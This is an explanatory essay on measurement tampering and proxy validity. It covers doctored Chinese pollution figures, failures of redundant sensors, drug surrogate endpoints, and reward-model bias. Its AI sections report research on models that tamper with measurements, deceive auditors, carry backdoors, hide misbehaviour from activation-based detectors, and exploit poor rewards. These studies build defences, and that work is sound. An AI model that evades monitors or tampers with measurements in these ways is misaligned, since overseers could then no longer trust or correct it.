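Local governments in China once had considerable control over the data used to judge their air quality. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of discussion slides from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER), summarises the history. From about 2008 to 2012, there were few monitors, and cities reported their own "Blue Sky Days". Researchers found that results bunched at the cutoff for a Blue Sky Day, which suggested manipulation. Between 2013 and 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities.

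China introduced automatic pollution monitoring partly "to counter suspected tampering at the local level" (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022). Different cities automated on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* uses this change to estimate how far the earlier figures had been from the truth. Its 654 regression discontinuity designs compare reported pollution just before and just after the day of the change.

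A city's reported pollution level is M = T + U, where T is the true pollution and U is the error. Automating the monitors doesn't make the air dirtier, so T should barely change that day, and any jump in M comes from U. Reported concentrations of PM10, the particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. If error explains the whole rise, a city whose true level was 135 had been reporting 100, about 26% too low.

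In its note on the study, the American Economic Association gives an average rise of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after automation. The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, and in 33 it was also statistically significant. This suggests that the effect didn't come only from a few dishonest cities.

A jump on the day of automation could also come from a difference between the old and new equipment, without any manipulation. In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues report that underreporting before automation was greater in poorer cities and in cities with higher true pollution. An instrument that always read a quarter too low would also underreport by more in dirtier air. The link with income is harder to explain by a difference in equipment, though poorer cities might have had worse instruments. The pattern fits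 manipulation better than a uniform difference between instruments, but it doesn't show who changed a particular figure, or how.

The false figures affected people who had no part in judging officials. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that residents had probably bought too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

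Automation closed one path but not all of them. ABFER's slides discuss newer evidence of underreporting through collusive ties with monitors. These ties formed in response to a reform, and the study traces them through procurement. An auditor who replaces a person with a machine should add nodes for whoever buys, installs and maintains it.

### When more sensors help

Suppose the owner installs three monitors, and somebody or something corrupts each one with probability 10%, independently of the others. The probability that all three fail together is:

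0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose all three send their figures through one data channel, which somebody corrupts with probability 5%. The owner gets three false figures if the channel fails, or if the channel works but all three monitors fail:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1%

The shared channel makes complete failure about fifty times as likely, and adding monitors hardly helps:

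| Monitors | All false, separate channels | All false, shared channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 5.0% |

These figures assume that the owner is deceived only if every monitor is false. If she believes any two that agree, and corrupted monitors all show the same false figure, her probability of being deceived with separate channels rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. If she investigates whenever the monitors disagree, she can also learn from partial failures, because tampering that doesn't reach all three monitors will often leave a visible contradiction. One or two of the three are false in 27% of cases.

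The larger problem is the assumption that the monitors fail independently. That may be reasonable for accidental faults, or for monitors that different people control, but a manager's decision to cheat can make all the monitors fail together. Suppose one manager in ten is willing to cheat and can reach every inlet. If each of those managers filters all three inlets, all three monitors fail in 10% of offices, and the extra monitors have only made cheating take more effort.

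As a general rule, redundant sensors don't protect a measurement when the optimiser can affect a cause they share. The auditor traces the causes of each sensor's figure and marks every variable, apart from the target and its causes, that appears in all the traces. She then checks which of these the optimiser can affect. Humid weather may make every monitor read too high, but the manager can't change the weather. He may well be able to influence the technician who services all three monitors, or the program that averages their figures.

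The sensors may also all miss the same thing. If the owner buys three copies of a monitor that counts only larger particles, the manager can meet the limit with a filter that catches only those. A different kind of sensor would help more than a fourth copy. Zou could detect the difference between monitored and unmonitored days in the United States because the satellite also collected data on days when the ground monitors didn't.

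If no single cause connects all the sensors, the auditor should count how many separate actions the optimiser would need to corrupt them all. For example, a manager who wants to corrupt three locked monitors may have to bribe three people if each key is held by a different person who doesn't work for him. If the monitors share a data channel, he only needs to corrupt that channel, however many monitors there are.

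### Detecting tampering from several measurements

An owner with several monitors may still receive figures that agree but are all false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studies whether a language model can help to recognise such cases. The paper uses "measurement tampering" to mean an AI system manipulating several measurements to make a bad outcome look good.

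Each example in their datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In a trusted set, the measurements always match the truth, because people understand these cases well enough to rule out tampering. In an untrusted set, they may not. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. A detector may learn from the texts and the measurements, but not from the true answers in the untrusted set.

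For the office, the trusted set might be the hours when the owner's technician sat beside the monitors, and the untrusted set would be all other hours.

Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The four datasets are:

- **Diamond in a vault.** Short computer programs simulate a robber and a protector who act on a vault with a diamond in it. The measurements are the greatest hardness and shine of the contents and a printed description of them. For example, a robber may take the diamond while a rock of the same hardness remains. The training data contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.
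- **Generated stories.** The language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target and a plan to reach it. An auditor in the story looks at the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the system plans to deceive the auditor. GPT-4 also judged what each check would find and whether the company would really have the money.
- **Text properties.** Each example contains a text and a list of conditions, and every condition that the text meets triggers changes to it. The measurements look for the changes that the last condition should cause, but other conditions can cause similar ones. The question is whether the text meets the last condition.
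- **Function correctness.** The measurements are the results of test cases, and the question is whether a program is correct. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer.

Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements from the text. They reasoned that the model may have to infer what really happened to predict them. That information is hard to extract because training rewards the model for predicting the measurements even when they are false.

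Their simple baselines either trained a model on the trusted set alone or used the measurement predictor's own confidence. Most of the other methods trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text:

- One probe learned on the trusted set to tell cases with only positive measurements from the rest.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* learned to recognise cases where the measurements contradict each other. Roger and colleagues then looked for the same signs in cases where the measurements agree.
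- *Dirtiness probing* learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* first removed from the activations the direction that best showed whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted set.

Another method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, trained the model itself. It excluded the untrusted cases with a negative measurement when training the combined prediction, so that the model would be less likely to learn to base this prediction on signs of tampering.

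| Dataset | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive | Results in separating real from fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods did much better than the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect; the baselines failed or ranked cases the wrong way round |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines but not a probe trained on the true answers |
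| Function correctness | 0.80 | No method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and the baselines did better than most of the new methods |

Roger and colleagues say in their summary of the results that the four methods come close to a probe trained on the true answers on the diamond dataset, but they deny this when they discuss that dataset. Their finding that the methods outperform the baselines is safer to rely on.

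Roger and colleagues suggest a reason why detection worked better on the first two datasets. If somebody tampers with two cameras and succeeds with only one, the footage is contradictory, which seldom happens without tampering. The detector can therefore learn what tampering looks like from failed attempts. In the last two datasets, contradictions also have innocent causes. For example, a program with an ordinary mistake may pass three test cases and fail two. But these datasets were also harder in other ways, and the researchers say they don't know how much of the failure comes from the methods.

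A more serious unresolved problem is that the benchmark's examples are fixed, so nothing in it tries to evade the detector. An AI system trained to avoid detection would learn to leave fewer of the contradictions that the most promising method learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering instead. A detector also can't easily distinguish an AI system that tampers with a sensor from one that protects the sensor against somebody else, because a failed attempt would leave the same evidence in both cases.

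### Detecting unusual processing inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require several measurements. It tests whether a model produced an output by its usual internal process, as observed on trusted cases, or by a different one. A language model that satisfies its evaluator without doing the task might show unusual activations even if its answer looks normal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to behave in two ways. The model was supposed to answer as well as it could if the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names such as Bob. The detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like cases on hard questions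 with new names.

The results depended heavily on the task and the model. On five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, and for Llama 3.1 8B the best detector scored 1.000 on all five. On questions about the sentiment of a text, the averages were 0.49 for Mistral 7B and 0.53 for Llama, about the same as guessing. On questions about city populations, Mistral averaged 0.91 and Llama 0.49.

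Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule on several tasks, so its activations may have contained nothing unusual to find. The population questions were severely imbalanced, with nearly all the easy answers "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". The sentiment result is more worrying, because the model behaved differently for the two kinds of name and the detectors still mostly missed the difference.

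Some of the successes may also be misleading. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and a detector could do well by noticing the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on almost every task. On one arithmetic task, detectors scored well on Mistral although its behaviour barely changed with the name, so they were presumably detecting something other than the behaviour.

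Adding detectors had the same problem as adding monitors to a shared channel. Two ways of scoring the same activations gave results that correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. A third, which first broke the activations down into simpler features, correlated at 0.99 with one of them. Detectors that estimated how parts of the model affected its answer correlated less with these, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve performance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods might be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them where a failure would be serious.

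An attacker can also change activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to keep their activations looking normal while they misbehaved. The paper's method examines the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of its activations.

The method changes the model's parameters slightly, many times. After each change, it records how strongly the model still favours its original output on the suspect case and how well it does on each trusted case. If two cases depend on the same internal mechanisms, a change that harms one will usually harm the other, so their results rise and fall together. The detector flags a case if its results correlate little with those of the trusted cases.

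Lyons Keenan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for why this should work. Ordinary testing would probably catch a hidden mechanism that disturbed normal performance. One that survives testing must therefore depend mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect normal cases, so its results vary separately from the results in normal cases. In practice, the separation is only partial.

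They tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain trigger. For image models, they used a rating that rises as a defence blocks more attacks and falls as it loses accuracy on normal images. A perfect defence scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best of the versions that check images one at a time scored 0.93, averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. With 0.1% of the images altered, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

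On language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. In one test, the model misbehaved if a biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, and the best of the four activation-based detectors scored 0.761. When the researchers had trained the model to hide the backdoor from such detectors, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910, respectively.

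These results are strong, but they concern planted mechanisms. A model that discovers during training how to influence its own evaluation may do so with much the same mechanisms it uses for honest work, and the tests don't show whether the method would detect this. The method also needs a trusted set in which the model reached its answers by normal means, since correct answers alone aren't enough. It takes much more computation than detectors that run the model once. Someone also has to choose the alarm threshold. In the image tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best rating, which can't be done without already knowing which cases are attacks.

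The method also flags images unlike anything in the training data, and these may be unusual for innocent reasons, so a flag doesn't prove tampering either.

### Telling a false reading from a real change

Suppose the monitor's figure suddenly drops from 40 to 8, and the owner wants to know whether the air has improved or the figure is wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) treats this as a causal question, using a graph with two nodes for every variable, its true value X* and its recorded value X. Normally the two are equal. The true values affect one another, while each recorded value depends only on its own true value.

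In a *measurement anomaly*, something replaces the recorded value but leaves the true value alone, so nothing further along the graph changes. In a *mechanistic anomaly*, something replaces the process that produces the true value, so the effects can spread. The inlet filter causes a measurement anomaly, while new room filters cause a mechanistic anomaly, which is what the owner wants here.

To tell them apart, the owner needs to look at what the room air affects. Suppose outdoor air affects room air, and room air determines how much dust collects on a plate that she weighs each day:

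outdoor air → room air → dust on the plate

On the day the figure falls to 8, the outdoor air is as dirty as usual and would normally give a room level of 40. If the plate has collected as much dust as it would at 40, a false reading alone explains both the low figure and the dust. The alternative requires two anomalies, a real improvement in the room air and a separate source of extra dust on the plate. If each kind of anomaly has a probability of 1% and they occur independently, the first explanation has a prior probability of about 1% and the second about 0.01%. She should strongly favour the false reading unless the details of the data support the alternative. If the plate has collected only as much dust as it would at 8, she should favour a real change in the room for the same reason.

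The method depends on the plate, because if room air affected nothing else that she recorded, the two kinds of anomaly would look the same. Room air would then be a *sink node*, a true variable that affects no other true variable in the graph. Suhr and colleagues show that even unlimited data can't separate the two kinds of anomaly at a sink node when both replace the usual value with the same spread of values. An owner who records only the outdoor air and the monitor's figure can learn how often something goes wrong with the room's figure, but not how often the cause is a false reading. This is a good reason to measure a consequence of the target as well as the target.

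For variables that do affect others, Suhr and colleagues prove that one can work out how often each kind of anomaly occurs, except for certain very special parameter values. The proof assumes:

- The causal graph and the normal behaviour of the system are already given, and no hidden variable affects two of the true variables.
- Each true value is a polynomial function of its causes, of a fixed maximum degree, plus normally distributed noise.
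- Anomalies at different variables occur independently, and the replacement values don't depend on the rest of the system.
- For each variable, both kinds of anomaly draw their replacement values from the same normal distribution.

The theorem concerns overall rates. Even an owner who knows these rates exactly will sometimes misclassify a single reading, because a false reading can look like a rare but genuine one.

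Suhr and colleagues also built a practical algorithm, CALI, and tested it on real data. With the true graph of the Causal Chambers devices, it put 90% of the variables responsible for medium-sized anomalies at the top of its rankings. It did worse with a graph learned from the data. All the methods they compared did poorly on a biological dataset with weak anomalies. In New York taxi records, CALI flagged a distance of 9.4 miles for a 0.2-minute ride as a false reading, since the fare and coordinates indicated a very short trip. It flagged fares of $52 as a change in mechanism, and $52 turned out to be the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport.

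An optimiser can break several of the assumptions on purpose. Once the manager fits the inlet filter, it affects every reading, so the anomalies aren't rare, and an algorithm trained on those records may treat the filtered figures as normal. If he can also reach the dust plate, he can make it agree with the false figure. The owner, preferring a single cause for both readings, would then believe that the air had improved. Like an extra monitor, the plate helps only if it and the figure share no cause that the manager can reach.

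The separation between true and recorded values also breaks down when a reading affects the system. Suppose a controller sets the speed of the room filters from the monitor's reading. A false low reading then slows the filters, the air gets dirtier, and more dust settles on the plate. The false reading has spread through the graph as a real change in the room would. Suhr and colleagues say that this kind of feedback violates their model. The owner could restore the separation by giving the controller its own sensor, but then nobody who relied on the controller would have a reason to keep the owner's monitor accurate.

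## Testing by intervention before relying on the measurement

The dust plate in the last section could show the owner that the office monitor's figure was already false, but she would rather know in advance how far somebody can move the figure without changing the air. She can't learn this from past records, because nobody had filtered an inlet when they were made, but she can run an experiment. She filters the inlet herself, records both the monitor's figure and an independent reading of the air, and estimates the filter's effect on each.

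Suppose she has sixty similar rooms and draws lots to split them into three groups of twenty. She leaves the first group alone, runs room filters in the second and fits inlet filters in the third. After a week she compares the averages:

| Group | Monitor's figure | Air at the desks |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 40 | 40 |
| Room filters | 25 | 25 |
| Inlet filters | 25 | 40 |

Subtracting the first row from the others gives the effects. Room filtering lowers both the figure and the desk air by 15, while inlet filtering lowers the figure by 15 and leaves the desk air unchanged. Dividing by the amount of filtering gives the effects per unit, which she needs to check whether the measurement is separable. Assigning the filters by lot matters because the manager might otherwise put them in the dirtiest rooms, and the comparison would then mix the filters' effects with existing differences between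 the rooms.

The desk readings have to come from something that the tested action can't affect, such as a technician with a handheld counter. Sending the technician every hour would be too expensive to do indefinitely, which is why the owner wants a monitor, but she can afford it for one week.

The estimate of 0 for the inlet filters is uncertain. If the air differs between rooms with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of a difference between two groups of twenty is 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 2.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 5. The owner can narrow this range by measuring every room before and after. If the change from one week to the next varies between rooms with a standard deviation of only 2, the range shrinks to about −1.2 to 1.2. Failing to find an effect on the target doesn't show that there is none, so the owner should decide beforehand how large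 an effect would matter and use enough rooms to rule out an effect of that size.

### Choosing the actions

The auditor can find most of the actions to test in her causal graph. She should start with those that change the reading most for the least effort, since an optimiser would prefer them. She should try each action at several strengths, because a small filter near the monitor, for example, might clean the desk air slightly at low power but stir up dust at high power. If the graph suggests that two actions interact, as ventilation and an open door do, she should also test them together.

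Her graph may leave out the action the manager will eventually use. One remedy is to offer someone a reward for lowering the figure in a few test rooms with as little effort and expense as possible, and watch what that person does while the technician measures the desks.

The list of possible actions is much longer for a language model, because an answer can vary in countless ways. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automatically generates possible explanations for the scores a reward model gave to 50 pairs of answers, then filters them using edited answers. Six candidate features remained. Most were more specific than "length" or "confidence", so a tester could edit them directly.

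If the auditor has tested nine of the ten actions the manager can take, her results apply to the tenth only if it works through the same variables as the others. Without testing the tenth, she can rule it out only by an argument from the graph, for example that no directed path leads from it to the figure.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Testing measurements in this way is most developed in medicine. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates shorten trials, because researchers may have to wait years for enough strokes or deaths to compare two groups.

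In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a good surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers usually state his criteria as four conditions:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the outcome.
- The surrogate is associated with the outcome.
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

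With M for the surrogate, T for the outcome and Z for the treatment a patient received, the last condition is:

P(T | M, Z) = P(T | M)

This resembles the earlier condition for a measurement that causes its target, except that it uses the values of M that patients happened to have rather than values that somebody set. Suppose a drug normalises heart rhythm and does nothing else. Patients with a normal rhythm on placebo are mostly healthy, while those with a normal rhythm on the drug include sicker people whose rhythm is normal only because of the drug. At the same value of M, more of the drug group may die, so this condition can fail even though the drug has no harmful effect.

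The criteria are also hard to use, because researchers can check them only in a trial that measured the real outcome, where they didn't need a surrogate. The surrogate would be useful in later trials, but those may test drugs that work differently.

### How a better surrogate can mean a worse outcome

A drug can improve a surrogate, the surrogate can be good for patients, and the drug can still harm them. This is the surrogate paradox. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 1, each unit of the surrogate improves the outcome by 0.5, and the drug also harms the outcome by 0.8 through a separate effect:

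0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3

A trial that measured only the surrogate would report a success.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described two other ways in which the paradox can arise. One is that the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, so that they correlate although raising the surrogate doesn't help. The other can occur even if the drug acts only through the surrogate and the surrogate helps everyone. Suppose two groups of patients, equal in size, respond differently:

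| Patients | Drug's effect on surrogate | Benefit per unit of surrogate | Drug's effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Group B | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Average | +1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The averages are the same as in the first example, although this drug has no separate harmful effect. It raises the surrogate in patients who gain little from the increase and lowers it in those who need it raised. Multiplying the two averages would predict a benefit of 0.5. A trial that measured the outcome would reveal the harm in both examples, even if nobody knew which one applied.

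### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress these beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did.

The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and went on only with patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. They then randomly gave these patients either that drug or a placebo. This favoured the drugs, since everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991, after patients had been in the trial for ten months on average:

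| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs and continued the trial with a third, moricizine, but later stopped giving that too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

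The usual explanation is that the drugs could trigger fatal arrhythmias in damaged hearts, which corresponds to the separate effect of −0.8 in the example. The association between extra beats and death was real, and doctors had observed it in many patients. They could use it to identify patients in danger, but not to predict what a drug would do.

### Validation across many trials

A single trial shows what one drug does to the surrogate and the outcome. To learn whether the surrogate works for a class of treatments, researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues set out a method for this in 2000. Each trial provides one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict the treatment's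 effect on the outcome in a new trial that measures only the surrogate.

This correlation is between *effects*, and it can be weak even if the surrogate and the outcome correlate strongly among patients. The equivalent in the office would be to test many actions, plot each action's effect on the figure against its effect on the desk air, and check whether the points follow a line. The point for the inlet filter would lie far from that line.

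The line also depends on which treatments the past trials tested. If they all tested the same type of drug, and those drugs had no serious side effects, the points could lie almost exactly on a line that fails for an untested type.

Many surrogates in official use lack even this evidence. *Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Joshua Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer, all from the US Food and Drug Administration's table of surrogates that can support drug approvals. For 22 of them, the researchers found no suitable meta-analysis that compared effects on the surrogate with effects on a clinical outcome. They concluded that most of the 37 lacked strong evidence of an association between the two. A surrogate without this evidence may still be valid, but a doctor can't tell how much an improvement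 in it helps a patient.

### Editing one feature of an answer

A reward model is also a surrogate, since developers use its score in place of people's judgement of an answer. The earlier example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers was a hypothetical from the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The researchers didn't vary length to test it, although they mention seeing optimised models give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

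Later researchers test the idea by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the rest as similar as they can, and checking whether the score changes. But a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its typos or change its tone. Suppose extra length raises the reward model's score by 0.5 and correct spelling raises it by 0.2. The rewritten answer would score 0.7 higher than the original, and a tester who attributed the whole increase to length would overestimate its effect.

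*RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting the answer twice, first to make it longer and then to make the longer version short again. Both rewrites have correct spelling, and their scores differ by 0.5. The researchers found that simpler comparisons, which ignored such side effects and other associations, were substantially biased. Their method works only for features that a rewrite can change largely in isolation, and it measures the effect on the score, not what a language model trained on that score would do.

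Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language models used as judges. They exaggerated one of five features at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the independent reading.

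The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, the conflict exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness. But a strong preference for a feature wasn't always a fault. Models favoured answers with lists 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. A tester who had measured only the score would have picked out lists as the worst problem. (Three people's votes are a noisy reading of quality, and the questions were single-turn and in English.)

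Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided the need for human votes by using school mathematics problems, where anyone can check whether an answer is correct. For each problem they obtained an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a longer version of the correct answer. The average lengths were 184, 171 and 477 words. They then recorded how often each of five reward models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one:

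| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is long | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

If length had no effect, the two percentages would match. DeBERTa, an older model, barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the lengths were similar, but did well when the correct answer was longer. For the four newer models, the difference was in the opposite direction. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long right one.

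The long answers in the experiment are rewrites and the concise ones aren't, so some of the change may come from rewriting itself, as *RATE* would predict. Rewriting seems unlikely to explain why the direction of the change differs between models that scored the same answers, but it could affect the size of the changes.

Fein and colleagues also added an expression of uncertainty to the start of answers. When the correct answer began that way, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. A correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, even if the hedge makes it worse. In another test, they used only questions that a reward model could otherwise get right, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

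### Running the optimiser as a test

Editing tests only the features somebody thought of. A developer can also run an optimiser against the measurement and see what happens to the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did this on a large scale. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the study treated one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. It then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

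The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the optimiser chose the best of n answers according to the smaller model, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and for best-of-n it is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The score peaks at d = α/(2β).

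Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. Choosing among 4 answers then gives a gold score of 0.64, choosing among 148 gives 1.00, and choosing among 60,000 gives 0.66. A developer who tested the reward model with 4 answers would see a clear improvement and might expect more from a larger selection. The result for 60,000 would be hardly better than for 4, at far greater cost. A test therefore supports the measurement only up to about the amount of optimisation that it used. (The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, so these experiments can't show where it and they would disagree.)

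The legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* ran such a test with a deliberately poor reward. The reward counted citations, legal terms and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. As described earlier, it climbed during training while the separate "true reward" stayed near zero. The researchers also gave the model 320 yes-or-no questions that it hadn't trained on:

| | Before training | After training |
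|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

So correctness was flat only when measured by the true reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. From the table, its average would have been about 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 before training and 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03 afterwards. It hardly changed because the trained model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as far fewer right ones. A user who needs an answer would prefer the percentages in the first row. The value of an experiment depends on how well it measures the target, and here two reasonable measures give very different impressions of the damage.

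The responses may simply have run out of room before the verdict. The researchers had limited each one to 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, and had asked for the verdict at the end, but the reward kept favoring responses longer than that. The researchers can't yet distinguish running out of room from a learned tendency to avoid answering. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and the experiment used one model and one random seed.

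A short trial run would have revealed the problem. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50.0% at training step 15 to 33.3% at step 45, out of 476 steps. One of the researchers' warning scores, designed to detect answers that merely look expert, failed because it depended mostly on length, which the reward also favoured. The score rose almost to its maximum and stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

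A trial run can also expose side effects that editing misses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a good reward model and subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A likely reason is that a model penalized for length drops its hedges, which reward models mark down anyway.

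A test that measured only length would have recorded a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that checking a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss such failures, even when the true quality of each answer is known. They construct four starting models for which every score on that set is identical. After training, one has improved cleanly, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has exchanged one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has become worse because the correction went too far. The fixed answers can't distinguish these cases because training produces new answers that depend on the starting model.

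The same paper surveys 30 published methods for correcting such biases and finds that none reports the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone and no other had replaced it. It recommends a short optimisation run from at least two starting models, with quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user measured before and after. The researchers acknowledge that even this test covers only the listed features.

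### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Internet companies can run far more experiments than medical researchers. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product and compares what they do. The company often cares about a slow outcome, such as whether people are still customers in a year, but decides using a quick measure, such as clicks in the first week. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) proposes a way to score such quick proxies using past tests that recorded both.

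The score has three parts. C describes how well the proxy's effects correlate with the long-term effects across tests, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Directional accuracy, DA, is the share of tests in which both effects have the same sign. The fragility rate, FR, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect. The total is:

R = 0.6C + 0.2DA + 0.2(1 − FR)

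On advertising data, the best proxies had C = 0.71, DA = 1.00 and FR = 0.13, which gives R = 0.80. On data from a video service, the same proxies had R = 0.62, mainly because FR was 0.68. Decisions based on these proxies would have matched those based on the long-term outcome in 98.4% of tests, averaged over the two datasets.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Amudala had no collection of real tests and made 80 simulated ones, 50 of them by randomly splitting one advertising trial. Every part of that trial tested the same treatment, so the 50 true effects are practically identical and the estimates differ mostly by chance. The correlation between them mainly reflects that users who visit a site are also the ones who buy. This is the same kind of correlation among individuals that misled doctors about extra heartbeats. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 of these tests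 and in 29 of the 30 on video data, so a company that launched every change without looking at any proxy would have made the right decision just as often. Amudala's score also chose the same best proxies as correlation alone.

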